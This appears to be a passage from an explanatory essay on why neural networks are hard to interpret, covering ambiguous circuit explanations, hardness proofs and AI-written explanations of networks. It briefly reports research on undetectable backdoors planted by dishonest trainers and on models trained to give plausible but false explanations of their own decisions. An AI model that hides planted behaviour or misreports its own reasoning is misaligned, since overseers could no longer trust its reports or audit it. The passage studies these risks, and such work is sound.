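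Méloux and colleagues repeated the test on networks with between two and five units in each layer. As the layers grew, the typical number of interpretations of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Larger networks take longer to read, and they may also have more interpretations. But networks that had to learn several rules at once had fewer, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A language model uses each unit for many things, so its circuits could be less ambiguous than the results from these small networks suggest, though nobody can count their interpretations to check.

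It may not matter that several explanations fit. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with forces or with energies, and both give the same predictions. If the bank only wants to know which accounts its network will flag, any of the 45,543 explanations will do. But if it wants to know what will happen when it changes one unit, it needs an explanation that stays correct after the change. With ordinary software, a programmer can often settle such questions by reading the source code, where somebody wrote down one of the two rules.

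### Hard in general, easy in particular

The proofs of hardness apply just as much to machines that people do understand. A network can copy any logic circuit, gate by gate. For inputs of 0 and 1,

NOT x = max(0, 1 − x)

x₁ AND x₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and these two gates are enough to build all the others. Barceló and colleagues use this fact in their proofs, so part of the difficulty they find in networks comes directly from ordinary circuits. Rice's theorem is a still stronger limit on ordinary programs, and people reverse-engineer programs anyway. These results therefore can't explain why networks are harder to read than chips.

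Chip designers routinely use equivalence checking to compare a netlist with its hardware description, even though this problem is in general as hard as some of the intractable questions in the table. The check usually works because both versions keep many of the same storage elements, so the software can match these up and divide one enormous comparison into many small ones. As in Simas's digit program, the structure that makes the check possible comes from how somebody built the system.

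Trained networks might have structure of their own that makes them easier to read. Gradient descent isn't designed to make networks confusing, and the network that learned addition modulo 113 did so with a neat algorithm. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could be much easier than the worst case, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods for finding circuits so often disagree or fail. They also say this shouldn't stop anyone from trying. The single-input version of their task can be translated into a well-known logic problem for which good software exists, and this might work on many real networks.

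The network with 432 weights supports their caution. Nobody designed it to be difficult, and its task is simple, yet most of it remains unexplained. The two kinds of small network therefore support opposite answers, and it is hard to say which is more typical. Addition modulo 113 has a regular mathematical structure that a network can use, while finding the second-largest number in a list requires many comparisons that depend on one another. Much of what a language model does, such as choosing a tactful word, seems closer to the latter task.

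Someone can also make a network hard to read on purpose. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour in certain simple networks and that no efficient method can detect it, even with full access to the weights.

### If an AI does the reading

Computers are better suited than people to reading a trillion weights. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of 307,200 units in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. OpenAI scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict when the unit would be active. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. Models have improved a lot since then, but the AI agent in the *Pando* study barely improved on the best existing method for finding hidden rules.

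The hardness results apply to every computer, so they limit faster readers too. But an AI might find patterns that people miss, much as AI models found flaws in code that experts had read for decades. Researchers would then have to decide whether to believe its findings.

Some of an AI's claims about a network are easy to check. If the AI proposes five units as the circuit for one input, anyone can remove the other units, run the network once and see whether the answer stays the same, regardless of how the AI found the five. No quick test is known for the claim that no smaller circuit exists, or that this one works for every possible input. The AI would have to supply a proof, which might be extremely long. "This network never refuses a loan because of the customer's religion" and "this model will never help to build a weapon" are both claims about every possible input.

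Now suppose the AI does supply a proof. It writes a billion-line explanation of the bank's network, and a proof checker accepts every step. People have good reason to believe the explanation, just as they believe the proof about the seL4 kernel. But seL4 also has a specification that a person can read. If the billion lines have no shorter summary, people have no such readable description of the network.

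They could still ask the AI questions, such as which customers the network would treat differently if it ignored late salaries. They might get correct answers, check some of them, and use them to improve the network. That would be enough for many purposes, but people still couldn't read the network themselves, because only the AI could explain its parts. They would be relying on explanations from another network that they can't read. Zhong and colleagues trained models to give plausible but false explanations of their own decisions, so a fluent explanation isn't strong evidence of how a network works.

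ARC is aiming for something like this. It wants a program that takes a network's weights and calculates how often the network will make a certain kind of mistake, including mistakes too rare to turn up in testing. It calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability", because no person would need to follow the calculation. Someone could use such a program to learn how often the bank's network would wrongly refuse a loan without learning why.
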